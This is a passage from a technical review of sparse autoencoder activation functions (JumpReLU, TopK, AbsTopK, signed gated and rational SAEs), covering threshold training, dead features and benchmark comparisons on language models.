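*Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) gives the log-sum formula and notes that it reduces the bias of large values but doesn't eliminate it, because the penalty never levels off. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), an SAE trained on MNIST with a log-based penalty clearly separated large code entries from negligible ones, while the two groups overlapped with L1.

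None of these changes alters the activation's operator. A ReLU SAE trained with a square-root penalty still computes max(u, 0), whose implied penalty only forbids negative codes. The loss affects only the learned values of W and the biases.

For example, suppose an isolated feature occurs with strengths 1, 2 and 4. With λ = 1, the codes that minimise the square-root objective are the half-thresholding outputs 0, 1.61 and 3.74. Where a ReLU encoder's output is positive, it follows a straight line as the strength varies. The line through the two larger codes has a slope of 1.07 and gives 0.54 at strength 1, where the best code is 0. Lowering the bias enough to remove this activation would shrink the other two codes, so training settles on a compromise. An encoder with the half-thresholding activation could return all three codes exactly.

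### Training a threshold through a jump

Unlike ReLU, JumpReLU has a threshold parameter θ. Ordinary gradient descent cannot train it because the loss is piecewise constant in θ. Suppose a batch gives a feature the pre-activations 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2. Moving θ from 1 to 1.1 leaves every code unchanged, so the derivative of the loss is zero. When θ passes 1.3, the feature switches off on one input and the loss jumps.

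*Jumping Ahead* solves this by using the expected loss over all inputs, because averaging smooths out the steps. Let p(θ) be the probability density of the feature's pre-activation at the threshold θ. If θ rises by a tiny amount δ, the feature switches off on a fraction p(θ)δ of inputs. On each of these inputs, the penalty falls by λ, but the reconstruction error usually rises.

To find the change in error, let e be what remains of x after subtracting the decoder's bias and the contributions of all the other active features. With the feature on at strength θ, half the squared error is ½‖e − θd‖², where d is the feature's unit-length atom. With the feature off it is ½‖e‖². The difference is θ d·e − ½θ², so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ is

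(E[θ d·e − ½θ² | u = θ] − λ)·p(θ).

The paper's loss has no ½ on the squared error. Calling its sparsity coefficient c, so that λ = c/2, the published form is

(E[2θ d·(x − x̂) | u = θ] − c)·p(θ).

This form is ambiguous because x̂ depends on whether the feature is on or off when u is exactly θ. The paper's appendix sets the step function to ½ at the jump. The feature then contributes half its strength, the residual x − x̂ is e − ½θd, and the published formula is exactly twice the one above.

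Training has only a batch of inputs, and almost none of them will have u exactly equal to θ. The remedy is a kernel density estimate, which uses the pre-activations in a window of width ε around θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues implement it as a straight-through estimator, a substitute derivative that applies only in the backward pass. With a rectangular window, the substitutes are

∂JumpReLU/∂θ = −θ/ε and ∂(L0 count)/∂θ = −1/ε when |u − θ| < ε/2,

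and zero outside the window. By the chain rule, each input in the window contributes (θ d·(x − x̂) − λ)/ε to the gradient, and averaging over the batch gives the kernel estimate. The forward pass still uses the true jump.

Suppose the dictionary is orthonormal, with encoder weights Dᵀ and bias −Dᵀb, and let θ = 1, λ = 0.32 and ε = 0.2. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, four have pre-activations u in the window: 0.93, 0.97, 1.04 and 1.06. For the first two, the feature is off and d·(x − x̂) equals u, so the terms before dividing by ε are u − λ, or 0.61 and 0.65. For the other two, the feature is on and d·(x − x̂) is 0, so each term is −λ, or −0.32. The terms sum to 0.62, and dividing by 1,000 × 0.2 gives a gradient of 0.0031, so gradient descent lowers θ. Inputs on opposite sides of the threshold push it in opposite directions, so only their average is informative.

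In the original method, only the thresholds receive these substitute gradients. The L0 term gives no gradient to the other parameters, which learn purely to reconstruct x. By contrast, the recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) lets the substitute gradients reach all parameters and puts a tanh penalty in the loss:

λ_S·Σ tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖).

For a unit-length atom, the penalty is within 1 percent of its maximum once z exceeds 0.66, so for larger z it is practically an L0 penalty. If the data is scaled so that the average vector has length √n, the suggested λ_S of 20 makes an isolated feature worth including only when its strength exceeds about √20 ≈ 4.5.

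### Where the threshold settles

With the same orthonormal dictionary and tied encoder, d·e equals the pre-activation, which is θ at the boundary. The derivative becomes

(½θ² − λ)·p(θ).

It is negative for small θ and positive for large θ, so the expected loss is lowest at θ = √(2λ), the hard threshold of the L0 penalty. In the paper's scaling this threshold is √c, which appears there as √λ because the paper uses λ for its coefficient. The density affects how fast θ moves but not its final value, provided that p(θ) is positive along the way.

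The stationary threshold depends on the convention for x̂ at the jump. If x̂ included the feature at full strength, d·(x − x̂) would be zero and no threshold would be stationary. If x̂ left the feature out, the threshold would be too low by a factor of √2.

In this ideal case, training therefore makes the activation's implied penalty, ½θ², equal to the λ in the loss. This λ has to be fixed independently of θ. If the loss used the implied penalty ½θᵢ² instead, lowering θ would reduce the penalty for every active feature. In the orthonormal case, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ would be θ times the probability that the feature is active. This is never negative, so training would push the threshold to zero.

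Correlated features move the threshold away from √(2λ), because other active features may already account for part of x along d. Suppose that at the boundary d·e averages κθ instead of θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = √(2λ/(2κ − 1)).

In the earlier example of two atoms with an inner product of 0.6, the first feature alone falsely activates the second, and d·e for the second is then zero. If a fifth of the inputs at the second feature's boundary are false activations of this kind and the rest are genuine, κ is 0.8 and the threshold settles at 1.29·√(2λ). An encoder whose outputs are 25 percent too large has the same κ and threshold. If κ is above 1, because the encoder underestimates the feature or other features cancel part of it, the threshold settles below √(2λ).

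If half or more of the boundary inputs are false alarms, κ is at most ½ and there is no solution. The derivative is negative, so the threshold rises. It may stop in a region where false alarms are rarer. Otherwise it keeps rising until almost no pre-activation exceeds it, and the feature dies. Comparing ½θᵢ² with λ for each feature is therefore a way to find features affected by interference or a badly scaled encoder, and it takes little computation.

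The comparison needs a fixed λ, which not every JumpReLU SAE has. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a loss with the penalty λ′(‖z‖₀/T − 1)², where T is the target number of active features. With this penalty, the effect of activating one more feature depends on how many are already active for that input. If λ′ = 1 and T = 64, one more feature adds about 0.016 to the loss when 96 are active, but lowers it by about 0.015 when only 32 are. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that they used a quadratic L0 penalty and an additional frequency penalty, which prevented very frequent features from forming.

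### Operators with ordinary gradients

A continuous operator needs no substitute derivative. On firm thresholding's ramp (between θ and γθ), the output's derivative is γ/(γ − 1) with respect to u and −γ/(γ − 1) with respect to θ. Above the ramp, these derivatives are 1 and 0, so only pre-activations on the ramp contribute to the threshold's gradient.

As γ approaches 1, the ramp narrows and its slope grows without bound, reaching 101 at γ = 1.01. Halving the ramp's width roughly halves the number of pre-activations on it and doubles the gradient from each one, so the average gradient hardly changes but its variance doubles. The straight-through window has the same trade-off. A ramp of width ε gives a derivative of −(θ + ε)/ε with respect to θ, almost the same as the straight-through substitute −θ/ε. The ramp differs from the window in that it lies entirely above θ, the forward pass uses it,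 and the encoder also receives its steep gradient.

The loss penalty that matches firm thresholding is MCP. An L0 count is constant along the ramp of the activation, so it would again need a substitute. As with JumpReLU, the loss needs its own fixed penalty parameters.

TL1 requires more care because, in its continuous regime, the slope just above the threshold is 1/(1 − 2θ/a), which is 2 at θ = a/4 and goes to infinity as θ approaches a/2. If the learned threshold passes a/2, the operator enters the jumping regime, where ordinary differentiation accounts for the smooth part of the operator but not the jump. Half thresholding has this problem at every θ.

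Other continuous designs learn the curve itself. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the activation of a trained SAE with a ratio of polynomials followed by a ReLU. All features share the polynomials' coefficients. To copy a JumpReLU SAE, they first absorb each threshold θᵢ into the weights by dividing the feature's encoder weights and bias by θᵢ, subtracting 1 from the bias and multiplying the atom by θᵢ. Every feature then jumps from 0 to 1 at a pre-activation of zero, so one steep curve can approximate the activation for all of them. Before fine-tuning, the copy of a JumpReLU or TopK SAE came within 1 to 3 percent of the original's reconstruction error. Fine-tuning uses ordinary gradients throughout.

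Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, keep ReLU and change the penalty in the loss to a weighted L1 term plus λ₂‖z‖². The L1 weight is low for features that have been active recently and high for the rest. For an isolated feature with weight w, the best code is (u − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂) when this is positive. Lowering w removes most of the constant shrinkage, but the squared term also shrinks every code proportionally, by a sixth at λ₂ = 0.1.

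### Failures and how to recognise them

A **dead feature** is one that never activates over millions of inputs. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that with ReLU, a feature whose pre-activations have all become negative receives no gradient, so it cannot recover. In its February 2024 note, Anthropic blames L1 for killing features before they find a useful direction. Features still die with a non-convex loss. In *Aligned Training* (2026), SAEs trained with p-annealing on Pythia-160M levelled off at about 73 percent live features, and adding a method that aligns the encoder with the decoder brought the number of dead features close to zero.

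TopK features can also die, because training updates only the k features selected for each input. Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with strongly correlated atoms and no revival mechanism. Over 95 percent of the TopK features died at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41 percent for their own method. In practice, TopK training usually includes an auxiliary loss that revives dead features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead features in TopK SAEs trained with that loss on Gemma 2 9B, and few in JumpReLU SAEs trained without any revival mechanism. Anthropic's 2025 recipe adds a small penalty on inactive features and sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 features are active on each input.

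Dead features can also destabilise threshold learning. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced a training collapse on one layer of SmolLM3-3B to learned thresholds, acting through dead features. None of the runs that reset the thresholds of revived features collapsed, but all the others became at least partly unstable.

If a histogram of θ still has a spike at the initial value late in training, the window of width ε around those thresholds is probably empty. For each feature, a batch of N inputs puts about N·p(θ)·ε pre-activations in the window, where p is the density of the pre-activations. With N = 4,096, p(θ) = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, that is about two per batch, and a dead feature has none.

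A mismatch in scale has the same effect. If the activations double, ε must double along with θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start both at 0.001, on data with a mean squared length of 1. For 4,096-dimensional vectors of length √n = 64, the equivalent ε is 0.064, and Anthropic's ε = 2 is about 30 times larger. The *SynthSAEBench* experiments, on synthetic data, used 1.0 for both θ and ε. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), dividing activations by their overall standard deviation restored stable training across layers and models.

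A narrow window makes the gradient noisy, so thresholds move in rare, large steps and differ between runs, while a wide window biases the values they converge to. In the orthonormal case with λ = 0.5, the correct threshold is 1. With a window of width 1, the threshold converges to 1.13 if the density of pre-activations is flat, and to 0.94 if the density falls off as e^(−4u), because more of the window's inputs then lie below the threshold. If halving ε and continuing training shifts the thresholds systematically, the window was too wide. The window's shape matters much less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results with rectangular, triangular and Gaussian kernels.

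Their code trains log θ, which keeps the threshold positive. It also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first, so that negative values cannot influence the gradient when θ is smaller than half the window.

A learned threshold may not adjust fast enough to changes in the pre-activations, so the number of active features can miss its target. TopK avoids this problem because it fixes that number directly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise before the activation and trained JumpReLU SAEs with a quadratic penalty and a target of 256 active features. At the two highest noise levels, the SAEs ended with 122 and 203 active features because noise pushed pre-activations below the threshold faster than the loss lowered it. At a lower noise level, the count exceeded the target by 30 percent.

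A low L1 penalty with a high L0 count suggests that the SAE is reducing the penalty by shrinking its codes and lengthening its atoms, without making the codes sparser. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes this pattern when nothing constrains the decoder. Shrinking the codes also reduces Lp penalties, but by less. Making the codes ten times smaller cuts an L1 penalty by 90 percent and a penalty with p = 0.2 by 37 percent.

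Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* closes the loophole without fixing the atoms at unit length. It weights each strength in the penalty by the length of its atom, Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. The team considered this their most important change to training, and with the new setup fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end. With an L0 penalty, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dropping the unit-length constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in JumpReLU SAEs.

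## Choosing an activation: what the measured comparisons show

An implied penalty describes what an activation does to a given pre-activation. We can't use it to predict which activation will produce the best SAE, because training also changes the encoder, the dictionary and the number of features that stay alive. Finding the best activation requires measurements, and it is easy to compare activations unfairly.

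### Making a comparison fair

Letting an SAE use more features lowers its reconstruction error, often by more than changing the activation does. On Pythia-160m, Yin and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.0250 for a TopK SAE with 40 active features and 0.0191 for one with 80. JumpReLU SAEs with 38 and 75 active features had errors of 0.0262 and 0.0198. Doubling the number of active features changed the error about five times as much as switching between the two activations. A fair comparison matches the average number of active features, the dictionary size and the training data, and tunes each method's own settings, such as the penalty weight or the way training revives dead features.

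Even a matched comparison can favour the worse dictionary if it measures only reconstruction error. Suppose two orthogonal features of strength 1 each occur alone on 10 percent of inputs and together on 5 percent, and the SAE may use only one feature per input. With the correct atoms, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.05. Tilting each atom 13 degrees towards the other lowers the average to 0.038, because the error falls more on inputs with both features than it rises on inputs with one. Training to minimise reconstruction error will therefore produce tilted atoms, neither of which matches a real feature.

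Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that if an SAE uses too few features per input, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features learned mixed-up atoms and had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same limit. A researcher comparing the two on a plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct SAE.

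Allowing too many active features also mixes features, but less thoroughly than allowing too few. With 18 active features, many atoms were still correct, whereas with 5, every atom was affected. SAEs that started training with 20 active features and decreased to 11 recovered the true features, but those that started with 2 and increased to 11 never fully did.

Nobody knows the correct number of active features for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms as a guide, since it should rise when atoms absorb parts of each other's features. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply below about 200 active features. Classifiers restricted to a few SAE features also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. On one Gemma layer, the similarity stayed almost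 flat over a wide range above 200, so it is more useful for ruling out low settings than for finding the best one.

### JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs

In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. Each SAE had 131,000 features and trained on 8 billion tokens. They trained separate SAEs for the attention outputs, the outputs of the feed-forward (MLP) blocks and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds) at layers 9, 20 and 31. Their main measure was the rise in the language model's prediction loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs raised the loss less than gated SAEs did, and by the same amount as TopK SAEs or slightly less.

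JumpReLU and TopK had a different weakness. They produced more features active on over 10 percent of tokens, and such features tend to be harder to interpret. These features always made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 features, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that removing them could eliminate JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs.

Five people rated 405 features for whether each seemed to have a single meaning, without knowing which type of SAE it came from. The three types got similar ratings, but with 135 features per type, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. In a larger automated test, a language model described each feature and then predicted where it would be active. Gated features scored slightly lower than JumpReLU features, but scores varied far more within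 each type than between types.

Later measurements make the choice between JumpReLU and TopK look even closer. Yin and colleagues evaluated public SAEs from SAEBench, a benchmark suite that includes SAEs trained with the same pipeline. The results below are for dictionaries of 4,096 features with about 80 active, and the two models' errors are on different scales.

| Model | Activation | Active features | Squared error | Rise in prediction loss |
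|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | ReLU | 79 | 0.0304 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160m | JumpReLU | 75 | 0.0198 | 0.221 |
| Pythia-160m | TopK | 80 | 0.0191 | 0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 85 | 2.547 | 0.469 |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 84 | 2.004 | 0.188 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 80 | 2.067 | 0.219 |

ReLU is far behind TopK and JumpReLU on both models. TopK has the lower error on Pythia and JumpReLU has the lower error on Gemma, but small differences in sparsity account for part of each gap. Judging by how fast TopK's error falls as k grows, its five extra active features explain most of its lead on Pythia, and JumpReLU's four extra active features explain a bit less than half of its lead on Gemma.

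Error and prediction loss can also rank activations differently. At about 160 active features on Pythia, TopK had a lower error than JumpReLU (0.0130 against 0.0134) but raised the loss more (0.125 against 0.116).

With 65,536 features, TopK had a larger lead on Pythia, with an error of 0.0141 at 80 active features against JumpReLU's 0.0171 at 70. But only 24 percent of the JumpReLU features were alive, compared with 80 percent for TopK. That gap may come from whether and how training kept the JumpReLU features alive, rather than from the operator.

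JumpReLU has an advantage over BatchTopK when the number of active features is set too high. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that classifiers using a few JumpReLU features did much better than those using BatchTopK features at these high settings. They suspect this is because JumpReLU can give each feature its own threshold. On the synthetic data, JumpReLU also stayed close to the correct 11 active features across a wide range of penalty weights, whereas BatchTopK uses whatever number the researcher picks.

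### Signed codes

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all discard negative pre-activations. AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the k entries with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign:

AbsTopK_k(u)ᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest magnitudes, and 0 otherwise.

AbsTopK is the proximal operator of a constraint that allows at most k nonzero entries, of either sign. For u = (2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, −1.5) and k = 2, TopK returns (2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (2, 0, 0, 0, −1.5). AbsTopK keeps negative entries because some concepts come in opposite pairs. In one AbsTopK SAE, a single feature was positive for the word "man" and negative for "woman". A nonnegative code would need two atoms to represent both.

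They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, with k at about a tenth of the model's dimension. AbsTopK generally had the lowest reconstruction error. They then ran six SAEBench tasks. Their published scores, averaged here over the eight layers, are below. Higher is better on every task.

| Task | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
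| Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier | 0.254 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Disabling one classifier without affecting others | 0.315 | 0.258 | 0.278 |
| Changing one attribute without others (RAVEL) | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.683 | 0.663 | 0.669 |
| Avoiding absorption of one feature into another | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.666 |
| Unlearning hazardous biology knowledge | 0.846 | 0.818 | 0.838 |

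Zhu and colleagues write that AbsTopK outperforms the other two across all the tasks. That is true of the averages, but among the 48 individual results, AbsTopK was best in 40, tied in one and lost in seven. Its largest leads are on the first two tasks, which *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out of its evaluation because a 2026 audit questioned their reliability. On the other four tasks, AbsTopK leads the better of its two rivals by between 0.008 and 0.022.

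They also used the SAEs to steer Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B towards refusing harmful requests. On layer 18 of Qwen, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a test of such requests, from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 77.3 to 75.9. TopK scored 78.2 on HarmBench and 75.2 on MMLU. Steering along the difference between two average activations, a standard method that needs labelled examples, scored 80.6 and 75.8. On the other three layers, this method scored slightly higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench, and AbsTopK did as well or slightly better on MMLU.

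The JumpReLU baseline is weak. Zhu and colleagues varied its sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand instead of training it. Their SAEs were also trained on about 123 million activations, versus 8 billion in the 2024 comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence of how AbsTopK compares with a well-trained JumpReLU SAE.

The comparison with TopK is cleaner because both use the same k, but equal dictionary sizes favour AbsTopK, which can use each atom with either sign. A TopK SAE needs two features to do the same, one with the original atom and encoder row and one with both negated. The pre-activations of each pair are u and −u, and the larger is |u|, so a TopK SAE built from such pairs selects the same features as AbsTopK and gives the same reconstruction. The informative test therefore compares an AbsTopK SAE with M atoms to a nonnegative SAE with 2M.

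*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, from May 2026, runs such a test with a gated design. Let t = d·(x − b) be the projection of the input onto a feature's atom. In the recommended version, a gate αt + β with α > 0 decides whether the feature is active and with which sign:

z = max(gt + m, 0) if αt + β > δ

z = −max(−gt + m, 0) if αt + β < −δ

z = 0 otherwise.

z never decreases as t rises, going from negative values through zero to positive ones, so the activation passes the monotonicity test and has an implied penalty. When g = 1 and β = m = 0, the activation is ordinary two-sided hard thresholding at δ/α.

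The experiments covered three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At 64 active features, signed SAEs with 16,384 features explained nearly the same share of the variance as nonnegative gated SAEs with 32,768, with differences from −0.008 to +0.022. The signed SAEs' share of dead features was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

Those dead features make the result harder to interpret. On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, 73 percent of the larger gated SAE's features were dead when the two types preserved the model's predictions equally well. That left about 8,800 live features, compared with 16,300 in the signed SAE, which had half the nominal size. The experiment shows that the signed design makes better use of its dictionary under this training recipe, but not that one signed feature can replace two live nonnegative ones. Allowing signs also doesn't always prevent dead features,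 since half of the AbsTopK features were dead at k = 64 on the attention outputs of Pythia-1B.

There was also little support for the original motivation for signed features. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name opposite meanings for a feature's two signs. Interventions worked in both directions, so signed features can still be useful for steering. But most of their benefit seems to come from fitting more directions into the dictionary rather than from finding natural opposites.

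### Learning the shape of the activation

The activation that all features share in the rational SAE of Yin and colleagues, first released in June 2026, has the form

z = C_out·max(r(u/C_in), 0), with r(t) = P(t)/Q(t).

P is a polynomial of degree 9, and Q(t) = 1 + Σ|bⱼ||t|ʲ has degree 8. Since Q is never below 1, the ratio P/Q is finite for every t. Counting the two scales, the activation adds 20 parameters to an SAE.

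Because r(t) = t gives ReLU, the best rational SAE can't be worse than the best ReLU SAE at the same sparsity. Yin and colleagues also prove that, up to an arbitrarily small amount, some rational SAE beats a given JumpReLU SAE that averages k active features by at least gk in squared error, and a given TopK SAE by at least gk − c√k, where g and c are constants that depend on the SAE. The crucial assumption is that the errors in the codes still depend on the pre-activation after the best overall rescaling. For example, weak codes might be too large on average and strong ones too small. A shared curve can correct such a pattern, so the theorem assumes most of what makes the improvement possible.

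The proof for JumpReLU also uses a curve unlike the trained ones. It rescales the features so that each uses a separate interval of the curve, which rises over each interval and drops back before the next. With thousands of features, the curve needs thousands of turning points. A ratio of polynomials of degrees 9 and 8 has at most 16 turning points for positive inputs, so the theorem does not explain the experimental gains over JumpReLU.

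The experiments started with copies of public SAEs, fitted the curve to each original activation, and fine-tuned everything while keeping the number of active features near its original value. On Pythia-160m, this lowered reconstruction error for 47 of 51 SAEs and raised it for one. On Gemma-2-2B, it improved all 18 ReLU SAEs and 27 of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

Fine-tuning alone could account for some of this, so they repeated the procedure on three Pythia SAEs with the activation frozen. The table gives squared errors. Its rows have different numbers of active features (122, 155 and 160), so only comparisons within a row are fair.

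| Starting SAE | Original | Fine-tuned, activation frozen | Fine-tuned, activation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0260 | 0.0254 | 0.0169 |
| JumpReLU | 0.0134 | 0.0133 | 0.0131 |
| TopK | 0.0130 | 0.0129 | 0.0124 |

For ReLU, learning the activation accounts for 93 percent of the improvement, but the large gain required both a learned activation and a fine-tuning penalty that steers the number of active features towards a target. When Yin and colleagues used an L1 penalty instead, the rational SAE only reproduced the original trade-off between sparsity and error, whatever the penalty's weight. Fine-tuning with the target penalty but a frozen ReLU brought little improvement.

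JumpReLU and TopK SAEs gain much less from the upgrade. Among TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, the reduction in error grew from 0.6 percent at 20 active features to 13.3 percent at 640. For JumpReLU, it stayed below 6 percent up to about 320 active features. Classifiers that used all of an SAE's features were as accurate after the upgrade as before it (93.71 against 93.69 percent). This is weak evidence about whether the features remain interpretable, because a classifier with access to every feature can recombine badly separated ones.

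Nothing in the formula forces the learned curve to be monotone, and a curve that falls anywhere has no implied penalty. The starting curve for JumpReLU SAEs can already fail. In units where the target is a jump from 0 to 1 followed by a line of slope 1, it is

f(v) = (a₁v + κ²v² + κ²v³)/(1 + κ²v²), with a₁ = max(κ, 0.2625κ²),

where κ is 30 divided by the standard deviation of the pre-activations. If that deviation is 1, the curve shoots up to 4.5 just above zero, falls to 2.0 near v = 0.5 and then rises again. It has such a dip whenever κ exceeds about 8.5. Fitting and fine-tuning then reshape the curve, but fine-tuning can introduce failures of its own. In one run, nearly every feature became active on strongly negative pre-activations, and Yin and colleagues added a penalty to prevent it. To check a finished SAE, plot the curve over the range of its pre-activations, or test whether P′Q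 − PQ′ is ever negative where the output is positive.

The published curves look like thresholding operators. Those that start from JumpReLU or TopK keep a sharp jump, like hard thresholding. Those that start from ReLU develop a steep but continuous rise at zero, followed by a gentler slope. The closest classical operators are firm thresholding with γ slightly above 1 and TL1 near the limit of the parameter range where it is continuous. We can't tell these two apart from the plots because the curve's vertical scale is arbitrary. Rescaling the atoms can offset any change in it.

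### Adding a penalty to TopK

A sparsity penalty on TopK's surviving codes would shrink them, so Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, penalise the activations before selection and test two versions. The first is an L1 penalty on the positive pre-activations that TopK discards. For pre-activations u = (2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, −1.5) and k = 2, this penalty is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and it does not directly shrink the two surviving codes. The second is the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm of all the positive pre-activations. The square of this ratio acts as an effective number of active features, 2.9 in this example, and doubling u leaves it unchanged. Both penalties skip features that TopK selects for no input in the batch, because those features have no reconstruction gradient to keep them active.

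The tests used image embeddings from three vision models, with k at 32, 64 and 128. Each feature's score measures how similar the images that activate it are to each other. For a vision transformer on ImageNet at k = 32, the L1 version raised the average score from 0.346 to 0.474 and the ratio version raised it to 0.414, while reconstruction stayed as good or improved. On CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, the L1 version raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04. The penalty weights were chosen to maximise this same score on validation data, but a separate measure based on image labels also improved in nearly every case.

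The ratio penalty also made reconstruction less sensitive to changing k after training, which addresses the overfitting to k that Gao and colleagues found. This work does not test whether either penalty helps on language models, but both are easy to try.

### Half, firm and TL1 activations

None of these comparisons includes an SAE with half thresholding, firm thresholding or the TL1 operator as its activation. The compressed-sensing results for these operators don't show how well they would work in an SAE, because those results come from iterative algorithms that were given the dictionary.

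The rational SAE's curve is flexible enough to approximate these operators, but it improved most JumpReLU and TopK SAEs only slightly. This is some indirect evidence that replacing the activation of a finished hard-thresholding SAE with another shared curve has limited benefit for reconstruction, except perhaps when many features are active. Fine-tuning used only about 4 percent of the original training budget, and training a new SAE with such an activation could give a different result because the dictionary would adapt to it.

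A direct test would train firm-thresholding SAEs from scratch at several values of γ, such as 1.1, 2 and 4, alongside JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs. All would have the same width and training tokens, and the comparison would cover several matched sparsity levels and more than one random seed. Counting active features needs some care because firm thresholding can produce very small codes. With θ = 1 and γ = 2, it turns an input of 1.05 into a code of 0.1, which counts as one active feature just as a code of 4 does. Setting very small codes to zero before counting, then measuring the error again, would show whether they matter.

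### A decision guide

For a new SAE on a language model, the number of active features is worth tuning before the activation function. Sweeping a range that includes values of 200 and above, and scoring each SAE by classifiers trained on a few features and by the overlap between atoms, is a better start than copying the sparsity of an older SAE. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are reasonable defaults for the sweep. The table lists what would justify each type of operator and which result should change the decision.

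| Operator | Reasons to choose it | Result that would overturn the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Soft (ReLU with L1) | Ordinary gradients; small changes in input cause small changes in code; a convex sparse coding problem to check the encoder against | Hard-thresholding features prove just as stable when noise is added to the input, since ReLU already loses on error |
| Hard (JumpReLU) | Low error and loss at matched sparsity; a separate threshold for each feature; no sorting | TopK gives a lower prediction loss and better few-feature classifiers when both have similar shares of live features |
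| Fixed count (TopK, BatchTopK) | Exact control of sparsity; no threshold to train | Few-feature classifiers work better on JumpReLU at the same average count, or error rises sharply when k changes after training |
| Signed (AbsTopK, sign-aware gated) | More directions for the same number of atoms; steering in both directions | A nonnegative SAE with twice as many live features matches it, or the application needs each sign to have a clear meaning |
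| Continuous non-convex (firm, TL1) | Less shrinkage than soft thresholding; no jump at the threshold | An SAE trained from scratch shows no gain over JumpReLU in prediction loss, feature quality or stability under noise |

If JumpReLU and TopK perform equally well on these measures, JumpReLU is preferable because it needs less computation. It treats each feature separately, while TopK has to find the largest of all the pre-activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a fast approximate search for this step, which gave results similar to exact selection.
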